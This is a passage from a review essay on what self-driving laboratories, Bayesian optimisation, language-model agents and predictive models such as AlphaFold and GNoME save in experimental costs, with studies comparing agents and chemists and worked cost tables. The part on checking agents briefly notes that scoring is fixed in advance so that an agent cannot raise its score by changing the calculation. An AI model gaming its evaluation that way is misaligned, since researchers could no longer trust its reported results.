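Without these, three physical studies remain, too few for a reliable average. Their factors are 2.5, 10, and, depending on the target, 18 or 56.

The reference methods also vary. Adesiji and colleagues conclude that self-driving laboratories reach top results six times faster than random sampling, but only 19 of the 33 factors use random search as the reference, and the median of those 19 is 5. Six others use a grid or another evenly spread sample, six use another algorithm, and two use human choices. One of those two compares people with random search, so it provides no evidence about Bayesian optimisation.

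None of the 33 factors is below 1. The algorithms may be reliably better, but researchers whose algorithm did badly had less reason to publish a benchmark. Benchmarks also often leave out the experiments needed to set the limits of the search or develop the laboratory. Adesiji and colleagues see this as a reason to run long campaigns, which spread that preparation over more results.

### Comparisons with chemists

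Few chemists choose experiments at random, so comparing an algorithm with experts gives a better idea of what a laboratory would save. Shields, Stevens and colleagues published the best-known comparison, *Bayesian Reaction Optimization as A Tool for Chemical Synthesis*, in 2021. They varied the base, the ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal and changes how it behaves), the solvent, the concentration and the temperature in a palladium-catalysed reaction, and ran all 1,728 combinations before the comparison.

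They then turned the results into an online game. Fifty chemists and engineers from the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb and four universities tried to find the highest yield. Players chose five experiments at a time, up to 100 in total, and saw the real results after each batch. They could not look anything up. The algorithm played 50 times under the same limits, starting each time with five random experiments.

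The chemists' first five experiments gave a best yield about 15% higher than the algorithm's random start. By the 15th experiment the algorithm had caught up on average, and after the 25th its lead was statistically significant. It reached the best yield in every run, usually within 50 experiments. Of the 50 people, 28 came within 1% of the best yield and 32 came within 5%.

However, most players stopped before using all 100 experiments, often because they thought they had found the best conditions. Shields and colleagues therefore compared the players with the algorithm under two extreme assumptions. If players who stopped would never have improved, the algorithm was clearly better. If they would all have reached a 100% yield in their next batch, there was no significant difference. The researchers call both assumptions unrealistic, and the true result lies somewhere between the two.

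Stopping early can make sense when the aim is to cut costs. A chemist who stops after 30 experiments with 99% of the best yield has run 20 fewer than an algorithm that takes 50 to find the last 1%. The algorithm's clearest advantage was consistency, since 18 of the 50 people finished more than 5% below the best yield. They may have fallen short partly because all three of the best recipes used an unusual ligand. Shields and colleagues suggest that experts may favour ligands they know from related reactions.

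The game was also small compared with many real problems. A referee of the first draft objected that its search spaces had at most 3,696 combinations and five variables, while real reactions can have millions of possible recipes (*Peer Review File*). The referee added that running every reaction beforehand defeats the purpose of a method meant to avoid doing so. This is a fair criticism of the game as evidence of savings, but the full set of results was needed to tell how close each player came to the best yield. In the published study, the team also optimised two other types of reaction in the laboratory.

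Starting the algorithm with the chemists' first choices helped it early on but made little difference later. Chemical knowledge may matter more when experiments are so expensive that the laboratory can afford only a few. Some groups hope language models can supply this knowledge. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) compares a language-model agent with Bayesian optimisation on a colour-mixing task.

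The savings over people are much smaller in simple problems. *Tuning of Bayesian optimization for materials synthesis* (Nakayama, Shimizu and colleagues, 2022) simulated a search for the best synthesis temperature, with no other variables. Human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed 10. This result is the source of the review's lowest factor for Bayesian optimisation, 1.3. The algorithm reached 10 trials only with well-chosen settings, which a laboratory working on a new material would not know in advance.

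The algorithm had a larger advantage in a harder test that used real experiments. Sin, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence*, studied a nickel-catalysed reaction with 88,000 possible sets of conditions. Chemists at the drug company Roche designed two plates of experiments, and neither produced a successful reaction. The algorithm chose 96 experiments per plate and found conditions that gave a 76% yield and 92% selectivity. In another case, it helped the team find a better manufacturing process for a drug ingredient in 4 weeks, compared with 6 months for an earlier development campaign.

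These results are impressive, but it is hard to estimate a cost saving from them. The chemists stopped without reaching the target, so we cannot calculate an acceleration factor. The 6-month campaign was also not a controlled comparison, and the later team may have benefited from what the earlier one learned.

### The cost model of the robot scientist Eve

An acceleration factor doesn't account for differences in cost between experiments or the value of anything the algorithm misses. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) includes both in a cost model for Eve, the drug-screening robot that followed Adam.

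Drug screening normally tests every compound in a library and then retests the promising ones, called hits. The robot scientist Eve could instead test a random part of the library, retest the hits, and fit a model that predicts a compound's activity from its structure. It could then use the model to choose the next batch, favouring compounds whose predicted activity was high or uncertain. In the first full trial, Eve tested 4,800 of the library's 14,400 compounds, then ran three rounds of 96 compounds chosen using the model.

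The cost model compares this with testing the whole library. In simplified form:

net saving = cost of the compounds not tested − value of the hits missed − cost of the learning cycles

Suppose each compound costs $1 to test, each missed hit costs $200, and each learning cycle adds $50 to the cost of testing its 96 compounds. The robot tests 4,800 compounds, then runs 13 learning cycles. By then it has tested 6,048 compounds, or 42% of the library, and missed 10 hits. The laboratory saves $8,352 on untested compounds, loses $2,000 on missed hits and spends $650 on learning cycles, for a net saving of $5,702. If each missed hit cost $1,000 instead, the laboratory would lose $2,298 compared with testing everything.

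The same numbers determine when to stop. Another cycle costs $146, including its 96 compounds, so it is worth running only if it finds at least 0.73 hits on average. Early cycles easily find that many if the model is reasonably accurate, but later ones eventually don't because few hits are left.

Williams and colleagues found in a simulation that the cheapest strategy was to test between a third and a half of the library. Eve had physically tested all 14,400 compounds against enzymes from several parasites, and the researchers replayed those records through many cycles of learning because running thousands of cycles in the laboratory would have been impractical. They also varied the assumed costs and found that selective testing saved money under most conditions, especially with valuable compounds and fast tests. They expected the savings to grow with the size of the library.

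Testing a third to a half of the library cuts the number of tests by a factor of two to three, less than the median acceleration factor of 6. But Eve had a harder goal. Most searches in the review had to find only one excellent recipe, while a drug screen should find many different hits, because most will fail later.

Eve's best-known result did not depend on this kind of selection. The robot tested a separate library of about 1,600 approved drugs in the standard way, one after another, and found that TNP-470, a compound investigated as a cancer drug, blocks an enzyme of a malaria parasite. Williams and colleagues considered the library too small for selection to be useful.

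### When selection saves little

An algorithm can save only a few tests when there are few combinations to try. Two variables with five settings each give 25 combinations. If the search starts with ten tests, as in the lithium campaign, the algorithm can save at most 15, and a person looking at the first ten results might save nearly as many.

Noisy measurements make selection harder, because a poor recipe can look good by chance and draw the search towards it. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, noise increased the number of experiments needed, drastically so when only a narrow range of recipes gave good results. Repeating measurements helps, but halving the random error takes four times as many measurements. Good software can also limit the effect of noise. When Sin and colleagues added large random errors to simulated reaction results, their algorithm lost some performance but still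 worked well.

Choosing experiments carefully also matters less when tests are cheap and run in parallel. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* (2023) explains that shrinking reactions to fit on small plates gives chemists more data without a matching rise in material costs. One plate of 96 random recipes has a 62% chance of including one from the top 1%, and two plates have an 85% chance. An algorithm might need only 12 tests, but if it runs them one at a time and each takes a day, the search lasts 12 days, compared with one day for a full plate. At $1 per well, the algorithm would save $84 but take 11 days longer.

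This argument weakens when good recipes are very rare. Random plates would have been a poor way to search the nickel reaction's 88,000 conditions if only a handful had worked. Sin and colleagues avoided having to choose between speed and selection by having the algorithm pick a whole plate at a time.

Finally, Bayesian optimisation needs a numerical goal. Yield is easy to use, and researchers can combine several goals, such as high yield and low cost, into a single score. It is much harder to score how surprising a result is or whether it explains why a catalyst works. Even a simple score can mislead if the sample has a fault that the instrument doesn't detect. A chemist might notice that a film has cracked and discard the measurement, but the software would still use it to choose the next experiment.

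## Language models for planning experiments and analysing data

Bayesian optimisation can choose the next test, but people still have to pick the variables and their limits, express the goal as a number, write the program that connects the software to the instruments, and notice when a measurement has gone wrong. Language-model agents can now do much of this work. In the cost formula, they mainly lower h, the thinking time for each experiment, but they can also raise or lower n, the number of experiments.

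### What an agent takes over

Agents read papers much faster than people do, but the experiments they propose depend on which papers they find. In the Liverpool search for a light-driven catalyst, Yeow and colleagues started their agent 20 times with a set of papers and data they had picked, and 20 times without it. The agent built on the most relevant paper every time it had the set, but found that paper only a quarter of the time without it.

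With the set of papers, the agent proposed adding SDS in 14 of the 20 runs. SDS is a common detergent ingredient that turned out to raise the catalyst's output. Without the set, the agent proposed it in only 4 runs, and in half of the runs it came across a paper reporting that SDS harms a similar catalyst. Picking the right papers takes expert time, which isn't included in a count of the agent's reasoning hours.

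Agents also produce hypotheses cheaply. The Liverpool agent gave several for each batch of 16 experiments, for a total of 89 over 33 batches. It included a reason and a level of confidence with each one. But 30 of the 89 were about repeating or refining a type of recipe the agent already favoured.

Writing the software for a campaign normally takes a specialist. In Möller and colleagues' system, an agent writes it. The resulting program repeats the routine steps without calling the language model, which keeps the settings consistent and reduces costs. In a computer search for laser materials, the agent took lists of molecular fragments and worked out rules for how they fit together. Previously, an expert had to work this out, write a script and inspect the resulting structures by hand. The agent's rules correctly rebuilt all 1,129 molecules in a reference set.

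Diagnosing failed runs is harder, because an agent can use only the information it receives. Möller and colleagues had their agent look for a mixture of ethanol and SDS whose droplets meet a surface at an angle of 65°. Whenever a test failed, the agent's program recorded an angle of 180°, the worst possible result. The first failure was a recipe that called for more ethanol than the robot could add. The optimiser then avoided high ethanol levels for the next eight tests, although the best mixture turned out to contain the most ethanol the robot could add. Later the camera failed to measure two droplets, so the program recorded 180° for two promising recipes as well.

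When the agent reviewed the results, it found the mistake and proposed treating failed measurements as missing data. It carried over the 18 valid results, so nobody had to repeat an experiment. But the experimenter had to work out that the camera had failed because a backlight had moved slightly. The mistake wasted little time because this platform can measure about one droplet a minute. In the ETH catalyst search, eight misdirected tests would have occupied all four reactors for 32 hours.

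### The Liverpool comparison with chemists

Yeow and colleagues gave four chemists and an agent the same 368 results to start from, taken from earlier batches that the agent had directed. The chemists then chose another 160 experiments, and so did the agent, in two separate runs. Afterwards the researchers made the best catalyst from each search 15 times and measured how much hydrogen it produced.

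| | Chemists | Agent, run 1 | Agent, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different recipes tried | 88 | 75 | 64 |
| Average output of the best catalyst (µmol/h) | 126 | 117 | 103 |
| Standard deviation | 8 | 17 | 15 |

The chemists' catalyst was 8% more active than the better of the agent's two catalysts and 22% more active than the other. With this much scatter, the 8% gap could be due to chance, but the 22% gap almost certainly isn't. Only one team of chemists took part, and another might have done better or worse.

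The agent saved almost 34 hours of reasoning, worth about $2,000 at $60 an hour. A catalyst that is 8% to 22% more active could be worth far more than that to an industrial plant, though the difference might not matter for a first look at a new material.

Each hour of the chemists' time would also cover more experiments in a longer campaign. They spent 18 of their 34.7 hours studying the earlier results and planning the first 96 experiments before running any. The other 64 took nearly 17 hours, including time spent reviewing results.

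The agent's mistakes may explain part of the gap. One of the stock solutions contained a platinum salt that is only about 40% platinum by weight. The agent treated the salt as pure platinum, so its recipes contained less platinum than it intended, and more platinum later proved helpful. The researchers found the same error in most of the repeated starts in which the agent attempted this calculation.

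Another mistake affected many more experiments, 64 of the 160. After the sixth of its ten batches, the agent went back to an older recipe with less than half as much platinum solution as the best one it had found. The researchers reran the last four batches from that point with a new prompt. The table shows this version of run 1. The agent made the same mistake in two of the new batches, and the best recipe didn't change.

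The chemists also caught a problem that the agent couldn't have detected. During the earlier batches, they noticed from the shape of the signal that the most active samples had overloaded the hydrogen detector. The agent received only the size of each signal. The chemists shortened the light exposure from 60 minutes to 15, but 320 experiments had already used the longer time. A laboratory could fix this particular problem by giving the agent the raw signal.

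### Whether agents learn from results

An agent can choose good experiments because it already knows the field or because it learns from the results. An agent that doesn't learn from the results gains nothing from running experiments in rounds, so a laboratory could ask it for one long list of experiments at the start and avoid paying for later model calls.

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested this with recorded data from experiments that switched off single genes in human cells. In each of five rounds, the agent chose 128 genes from a list of more than 18,000, trying to find as many as possible with a strong effect. In one condition, the agent saw the true results after each round. In the other, the researchers shuffled the results so that each gene was paired with another gene's outcome.

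Shuffling the experimental results made almost no difference. With the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent found about 265 strong genes across five datasets when given the true results and 270 when given shuffled ones. Random choice would have found about 155. The agent's advantage over random choice therefore came from information about genes already in the model.

Gupta and colleagues also report that standard statistical methods beat the agents. This was true for agents using two small models, but the agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more strong genes than the statistical methods on three of the five datasets, so good background knowledge can partly make up for not learning. The comparison isn't quite fair to the statistical methods, which had to rely on gene descriptions taken from the small models.

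These models are now old, and newer ones seem to learn from experimental results. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), which covers the same kind of gene search, every language model did worse when the researchers hid which genes had been hits. However, a model the researchers trained specifically for such searches made better use of the results.

The colour-mixing experiment in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* is clearer evidence that an agent can use its results, because the agent couldn't rely on background knowledge. A robot mixed three dyes with water to match a target, and the prompt labelled the inputs x and the measurements y without identifying them. The agent, which used Claude Opus 5 and could write and run code, matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimisation needed 21 and 34 mixtures for two of the targets and did not match the third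 within 48.

The size of the advantage is less certain, because each method had only one attempt at each target. Bayesian optimisation also had to begin with 12 random mixtures, while the agent chose to begin with an equal blend and the four pure liquids. That is a sensible start for dyes, since each one affects the colour in a fairly simple way. With a better starting set, Bayesian optimisation might have matched the agent.

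### Combining agents with Bayesian optimisation

Several groups now use the language model for its knowledge and leave most of the learning to an algorithm. In a simple version by Gupta and colleagues, the language model proposes five promising genes or molecules, and an algorithm tests the untried candidates most similar to them. This matched or beat the statistical methods. Cissé and colleagues found that combining a language model with Bayesian optimisation worked better than Bayesian optimisation alone on two test problems, a ten-variable search for a hydrogen catalyst and a simulated game of pétanque. But in some cases the language model alone did as well or better.

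*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) also supports dividing the work. Across 36 assays, a language model in full control of the search ranked candidates no better than a version that made random changes. The language model helped when it only adjusted the predictive model and a fixed rule chose the experiments. Giving it regular feedback brought no detectable gain over asking it once for a recommendation. The results were too uncertain to rule out a small benefit, but if there is none, a laboratory could skip most of the model calls.

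The best combination of methods probably depends on how well researchers understand the problem. Möller and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that language models do best when a reaction resembles well-known chemistry. When little is known, the search has to rely on new measurements, and Bayesian optimisation is often the better choice. So a language model can replace some early exploratory experiments in a familiar field, but fewer in a new one, where those experiments are most needed.

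### Repeating tests and trying new ones

Repeating a noisy measurement helps show whether a high reading was luck, but it uses a test that could have gone to a new candidate. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) measured how five language models handle this choice. Each model had 60 simulated measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates, most of which didn't work at all. The researchers knew every candidate's true value, so they could tell when a model had wasted tests.

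They compared the models with simple rules, one of which retests the current best candidate a fixed number of times per round and uses the remaining tests on small changes to it. On an artificial problem, the simple rules that had no inside information used 24% to 38% of their measurements for repeats. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14% and often chose a winner it had measured only once.

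All five models ended with a slightly worse candidate than the simple rules did. Their final choices had true values between 7.62 and 7.76, compared with 7.87 for the rule described above. The starting candidate's value was 6.87, and the best possible value was 8.76.

The differences were much larger on real protein data. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried an average of four different proteins in 60 measurements. At $200 per measurement, a laboratory would have paid $12,000 to test about four candidates. GPT-6.1 Sol did far better and finished slightly ahead of the simple rule, although that lead could be due to chance.

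Some of the excessive repetition was easy to fix. The models had to name each new candidate themselves, and the simulation rejected most of their suggestions because the proteins wouldn't work. When Karim and Keon gave the three models a list of untried candidates, the models repeated fewer tests, and two of them chose much better proteins. Repeating too few tests was harder to correct. Replacing the last round of Gemini 3.1 Pro's campaigns with repeats of its top candidates recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by choosing the wrong candidate.

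The models in this test had no tools, but an agent that can write code, like the one in the colour-mixing experiment, could calculate whether a repeat is worthwhile. The chemists at Liverpool also repeated many tests, running most of their first 96 experiments in triplicate and using their entire last batch to retest three recipes.

### Analysing data

Analysis can lower the cost of a discovery by getting more out of measurements that a laboratory has already paid for. Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) describe several examples from their own research in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*. In one, an agent wrote software to work out the directions of 2,178 tiny magnets from images too blurred to show the magnets clearly, which nobody had done before with such images, as far as the researchers know. In another, an agent found a model of a light-emitting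 defect in a crystal that fitted the data much better than the group's own published model.

These results are useful, but Reed and colleagues selected six successful projects and don't say how often agents fail at similar tasks or how long a person would have needed. The examples therefore show what agents can do, but not how much they would save on a typical analysis.

In the flow-chemistry campaign, the operator asked the agent to investigate the first experiment's zero yield while the robot kept working. The agent retrieved the raw spectrum, estimated the background noise and checked that the instrument had completed all 32 scans. It found a strong signal from another substance but nothing where the product should have appeared, so the zero was probably real. The agent's program would have stopped the campaign after five such results in a row, since that would suggest a broken instrument.

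Analysis was also where the Liverpool agent most often went wrong. Five of the eight main errors that Yeow and colleagues list came at least partly from failures of the tool the agent used to run calculations. After one failure, the agent ordered a batch identical to the previous one, which used up 16 experiments. In its second run, people had to restart four of the ten batches because the analysis had failed. Better software could prevent many of these errors even if the language model stayed the same.

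A correct analysis can still mislead if the data are poor. In one of the computer searches by Möller and colleagues, the agent looked for molecules with an unusual ordering of energy levels and scored them with a fast approximate calculation. The scores ranked the molecules roughly correctly, but the calculation failed to reproduce the unusual ordering of energy levels. A laboratory that relied on the scores alone would have concluded that none of the molecules had the property it wanted.

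### The bill for an agent-directed campaign

Möller and colleagues break down the totals for their two flow-chemistry campaigns, €202.58 with the agent and €232.51 with people in charge, as follows.

| | Directed by people | Directed by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reagents | €73.19 | €26.07 |
| Solvents | €156.37 | €71.93 |
| Electricity | €2.96 | €3.79 |
| Model calls | – | €100.79 |
| Staff time | not counted | not counted |
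| Buying and maintaining the platform | not counted | not counted |

The agent's 23 experiments, including $109.55 of model calls, cost €30 less than the other campaign's 50. The missing items could easily reverse this small difference.

The agent's totals leave out the chemicals used in failed runs. The robot started seven runs that don't count among the agent's 23 experiments. Three produced no usable analysis, the operators discarded three after problems with the platform, and one never returned a result. If the chemicals for these runs cost as much as for the others, about €4.26 per run, they would add about €30 and cancel the saving. The total for the human-directed campaign may also leave out failed runs.

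Staff time could matter much more, since €30 pays for only 36 minutes at €50 an hour. In the agent's campaign, the operator sent it 69 messages and a technician had to prepare the hardware. In the other campaign, an operator designed the search and supervised the platform throughout. The agent may well have saved hours of work, which would make its real advantage far larger than 13%, but this is a guess because nobody recorded staff time for either campaign.

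The researchers counted only electricity as a cost of instrument time. The platform was busy for 34 hours with the agent in charge, or about 89 minutes per experiment, and for about 27 hours with people in charge, or 33 minutes per experiment. On these figures, charging €4.50 an hour for the platform would cancel the agent's saving. However, the 34 hours include set-up and checks, which the 27 hours may leave out. The agent's 23 experiments used the reactor and the analyser for only 18 hours, so on that measure a charge for the platform would favour the agent.

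The agent's final yield was also lower, at 58.8% against 70.9% for the human-directed campaign. At the same spending on consumables, that campaign was already ahead, with 63.9% after 18 experiments. It had reached that yield by its 10th experiment, at a cost of roughly €55. That experiment was part of the starting set, so the optimiser didn't choose it, and the result may have been partly luck. Möller and colleagues don't claim that either approach searches better, and one campaign of each kind isn't enough to show that.

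The agent's best conditions used about a third less reagent by weight. But under the other conditions the reaction took 2 minutes instead of 14, so the same reactor could make about eight times as much product per hour. The other conditions were also cheaper at this small scale, at €90 per millimole of product compared with €108, because solvents made up most of the cost and both sets of conditions used the same amount of solvent. A company planning to make the product would probably care more about these differences than about the €30.

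### When the price of model calls matters

The price of model calls changes faster than any other cost. At a tenth of the price, the calls would have cost €10 and the agent's whole campaign €112, less than half as much as the human-directed one. Free calls would have saved only another €10, so any further savings would have to come from the chemistry, the staff and the equipment.

The number of calls also varies widely. The table shows the cost of the calls per test for two computer searches and two robot campaigns from the same study.

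| Campaign | Tests | Model calls | Cost of calls | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ligands for nickel catalysts (computer) | 48 | 128 | $7.08 | $0.15 |
| Cobalt catalysts (computer) | 14 | 557 | $53.29 | $3.81 |
| Droplet angles (robot) | 28 | 148 | $15.45 | $0.55 |
| Flow chemistry (robot) | 23 | 1,108 | $109.55 | $4.76 |

A call to a language model cost between 5 and 10 cents in all four campaigns, so the total cost depended mainly on the number of calls. Problems increase the number of calls. In the cobalt search, 8 of the 14 tests failed, and the agent had to find out why. The flow-chemistry campaign lasted more than five days, with many interruptions and a change of goal.

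Even the most expensive of these campaigns cost less than two hours of a chemist's time at $60 an hour. If a test costs $200, as in the worked example, an extra $4.76 raises its cost by just over 2%. Model calls made up half of the flow-chemistry bill because the experiments were tiny and the bill left out staff and equipment. In most laboratories, the quality of the agent's decisions will affect the total cost much more than the price of its calls.

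### The cost of checking an agent's work

Agents make mistakes, so a person or a program has to check their work. Some checks cost almost nothing. The flow-chemistry platform automatically rejects conditions that its hardware can't produce, and a few lines of code could have caught the duplicate batch at Liverpool. Other checks, such as noticing that a platinum salt isn't pure platinum, need an expert.

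Reed and colleagues recommend handing part of the checking to a second agent, ideally one using a different language model. This agent doesn't see the first agent's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the same mistake. They also require every number to come from code that the agent has run, and they fix the scoring method in advance so that an agent can't improve its score by changing the calculation. In their experience, these rules greatly reduce the time people spend correcting and auditing agents, but they haven't measured the reduction. The extra reviews also add model calls.

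The Liverpool campaign gives a rough idea of how much checking is worth. An experiment in the worked example costs $140, excluding thinking time. At that price, the 64 experiments affected by the agent's return to an old recipe would cost about $9,000, more than four times the $2,000 the agent saved in thinking time. The loss would be smaller in practice, because these experiments still produced some information and chemists make expensive mistakes too.

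Suppose a chemist spends 15 minutes checking each of the ten batches before the robot starts. The checks cost $150 per campaign, which leaves most of the $2,000 saving. They pay for themselves if they lower the chance of a $9,000 mistake by about 2 percentage points. If experiments cost ten times as much, a reduction of 0.2 points would be enough.

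## Predicting results instead of measuring them

The selection algorithms described so far choose recipes, but the laboratory still has to test every one. A model trained on past measurements or physics calculations can make some of those tests unnecessary. The laboratory can accept the model's estimate in place of a measurement, or use it to rank candidates and test only the most promising.

### When a prediction saves money

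Accepting a prediction saves the price of a test but carries a risk of error. It pays when

cost of prediction + chance of error × cost of acting on the error < cost of the test

If a test costs $200 and a nearly free prediction is wrong one time in ten, skipping the test makes sense only if acting on a wrong prediction costs less than $2,000. The cost may be that low for a first look at a material, but not for a decision to build a factory.

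When the laboratory uses predictions to rank candidates, it still has to test the ones the model recommends. Missed candidates count as a cost, as they did for the robot scientist Eve, so the condition becomes

cost of predictions + cost of confirming tests + value of good candidates missed < cost of the tests otherwise run

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are good. A test costs $200 and a prediction costs $1. The model selects 80 of the 100 good candidates, but also some of the bad ones. The share of bad candidates it selects is its false-positive rate.

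| False-positive rate | Tests | Total cost | Good candidates found | Cost per good candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model, test everything | 10,000 | $2,000,000 | 100 | $20,000 |
| 20% | 2,060 | $422,000 | 80 | $5,275 |
| 5% | 575 | $125,000 | 80 | $1,563 |
| 1% | 179 | $45,800 | 80 | $573 |

With a false-positive rate of 5%, about six out of seven recommended candidates still fail, because there are 99 bad candidates for every good one. The model still saves a lot of money compared with testing everything, and the savings outweigh the loss of the 20 good candidates it misses unless each is worth more than about $94,000.

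The table leaves out the cost of the training data. If the laboratory had to run 2,000 tests to train the model, those tests would cost $400,000, more than three times as much as the whole search at a 5% false-positive rate.

### What AlphaFold replaced

Protein structure is the strongest case for prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which helps explain what the protein does and where a drug could bind. To measure the shape, biologists usually have to produce the protein in a host cell, purify it, crystallize it and work out the positions of the atoms from how the crystal scatters X-rays.

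Determining a protein's structure experimentally takes months to years and costs $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) gives a range of $100,000 to $300,000. Even a large US programme designed for high throughput spent about $66,000 to $138,000 per structure, and it solved the structures of fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected.

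Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, which biologists can read cheaply from DNA. It compares related proteins from many organisms to find statistical patterns showing which amino acids are likely to sit close together. In a blind contest held every two years, the winners' average accuracy score rarely exceeded 40 until 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020, about the level the assessors considered equivalent to an experiment. DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and had released more than 200 million a year later.

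Measuring the 200 million protein structures that AlphaFold predicted would cost $20 trillion, at $100,000 each. AlphaFold didn't save that much money, because nobody would have paid for all those experiments. Biologists had measured the structures of only about 130,000 different proteins in half a century.

Those earlier experiments also made AlphaFold possible, because it learned largely from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive of measured structures. A 2017 economic analysis estimated that replacing the archive would cost $12 billion. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, a page from the archive's US data centre, now gives a figure above $20 billion, assuming $100,000 for each of more than 200,000 structures. The 2017 estimate better reflects the data available to AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020.

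The $12 billion cost of the measured structures comes to $60 for each of AlphaFold's 200 million predictions, or $12,000 each if researchers only ever use a million of them. It would be unfair to charge the whole amount to AlphaFold, because biologists wanted the structures for their own research. But a field without a comparable archive would have to pay for many measurements before it could expect a similar model.

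### Experiments after AlphaFold

Hill and Stein looked at structures added to the archive between 2017 and early 2024 and found no decline after 2021, which suggests that predictions have not replaced measurements. Researchers weren't just finishing old projects, since more than 60% of the structures near the end of the period came from data collected after AlphaFold's release. CSA Trust's *Milestone* (2026) reports that the archive received more than 20,000 new structures in 2025.

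One reason researchers still measure protein structures is that the predictions contain errors. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted and measured structures, which found that around 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were in meaningfully wrong positions. AlphaFold 2 also usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a drug developer may need to know its shape with a particular molecule attached. Structural biologists have also spent years learning to do these experiments and may prefer to continue out of habit.

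Predictions have also made some experiments easier. X-ray data alone don't fully determine a structure, so researchers like to start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit. Before AlphaFold, just under half of the X-ray structures without any similar protein in the archive were solved this way. The share then rose by 21 percentage points, because a predicted structure can serve as the starting point. This saves time in the analysis, but researchers still have to produce the protein and grow the crystal.

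Mohnen and Gans find a larger effect on the kind of experiments that biologists do. They compared proteins that had confident AlphaFold predictions with proteins that didn't, in a sample of about 530,000. Full coverage by confident predictions raised the number of new experimental structures by 41%. Follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64%, and many of these showed a protein in a new shape or attached to another molecule. Structures of previously unmeasured proteins did not increase.

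These results fit Hill and Stein's finding that the total barely changed. The 41% is a difference between well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins, so part of it could come from researchers switching from one group to the other.

The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) analysed 5 million publications, patents and protein structures. According to Google DeepMind's (2025) summary, researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures, and these are more likely to be unlike known ones. This seems to contradict Mohnen and Gans, who find that AlphaFold shifted experiments towards familiar proteins. But the Innovation Growth Lab's result is an association, and AlphaFold's users might have measured more structures anyway, since another study cited by Hill and Stein found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. Mohnen and Gans followed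 the same proteins before and after the release, so their result is more convincing evidence of what AlphaFold changed.

The clearest benefit has come in research that uses structures without measuring them. Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins with no earlier structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. A team studying fertilisation in zebrafish used AlphaFold to identify a sperm protein, Tmem81, that seemed to help sperm recognise eggs, then ran further experiments to confirm this. Published early-stage drug research on proteins with newly predicted structures did not increase, although the data are noisy and companies keep much of their work private.

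AlphaFold has probably lowered the cost of many discoveries without lowering spending on experiments. Biologists got protein structures they could never have afforded to measure, and these gave them more ideas worth testing.

### GNoME and its critics

The benefits are harder to establish for inorganic crystals, which include many battery materials and semiconductors. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts whether a crystal is stable. A crystal is stable if no mixture of competing compounds has a lower energy.

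The researchers generated candidates, for instance by swapping elements in known crystals, and GNoME estimated their energies. They then checked the most promising ones with density functional theory (DFT), a slower method that approximates the behaviour of electrons, and added the results to the training data. After six rounds, more than 80% of the structures selected using GNoME passed the DFT check, compared with 1% in earlier work. This lowered the number of DFT calculations needed per stable structure from 100 to about 1.25. The search produced 2.2 million structures, including 381,000 that remained stable compared with all the others.

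But the 80% is a success rate in calculations, not in the laboratory. Merchant and colleagues called the result "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity", which annoyed many chemists. Cheetham and Seshadri examined parts of the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

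More than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in tiny amounts. Another 23,500 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together, these entries make up about 11% of the list. Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random and matched each one to a known crystal structure, usually a more symmetrical one.

The mismatch in symmetry points to a more basic problem with the DFT calculations, which assume a temperature of absolute zero. At that temperature, each metal can have its own fixed position, so the software lists an orderly arrangement as a new structure. At the temperatures chemists use to make these materials, metals that are very alike would swap places freely, and the result would often be a variant of a compound already known.

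Johannes Margraf, a computational chemist, later trained a model on measured crystals to estimate how common such disorder is. By the model's estimate, reported in *Nature* in 2025, 80% to 84% of GNoME's stable compounds would be disordered in reality. If that is right, a chemist picking entries at random would need five or six attempts on average to make one crystal with the predicted order, even if every synthesis succeeded. Disordered crystals can be useful too, but their properties may differ from the predicted ones.

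DeepMind first responded that it stood by "all claims" in the paper, according to Silicon Republic. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author, has since accepted that many of the ordered structures will probably turn out to be disordered. He describes GNoME as a way to find compounds that deserve further investigation. Cheetham and Seshadri partly agree with this more defensible claim. They consider the underlying approach sound and expect that some of the compounds are truly new.

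DeepMind also points out that other researchers have independently made more than 700 of the predicted compounds (736 in the original paper's count). These matches are good evidence that GNoME can identify compounds that exist, but they don't show that it saved any experiments, because the researchers made the compounds without using its predictions. They also don't give a success rate, since nobody has tried to make most of the other 380,000.

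Better evidence of savings would come from chemists who used the predictions to decide what to make. DeepMind says that GNoME's structures helped guide the synthesis of several new caesium compounds that may be useful in electronics or energy storage. Other prediction projects have also produced only a few new materials so far:

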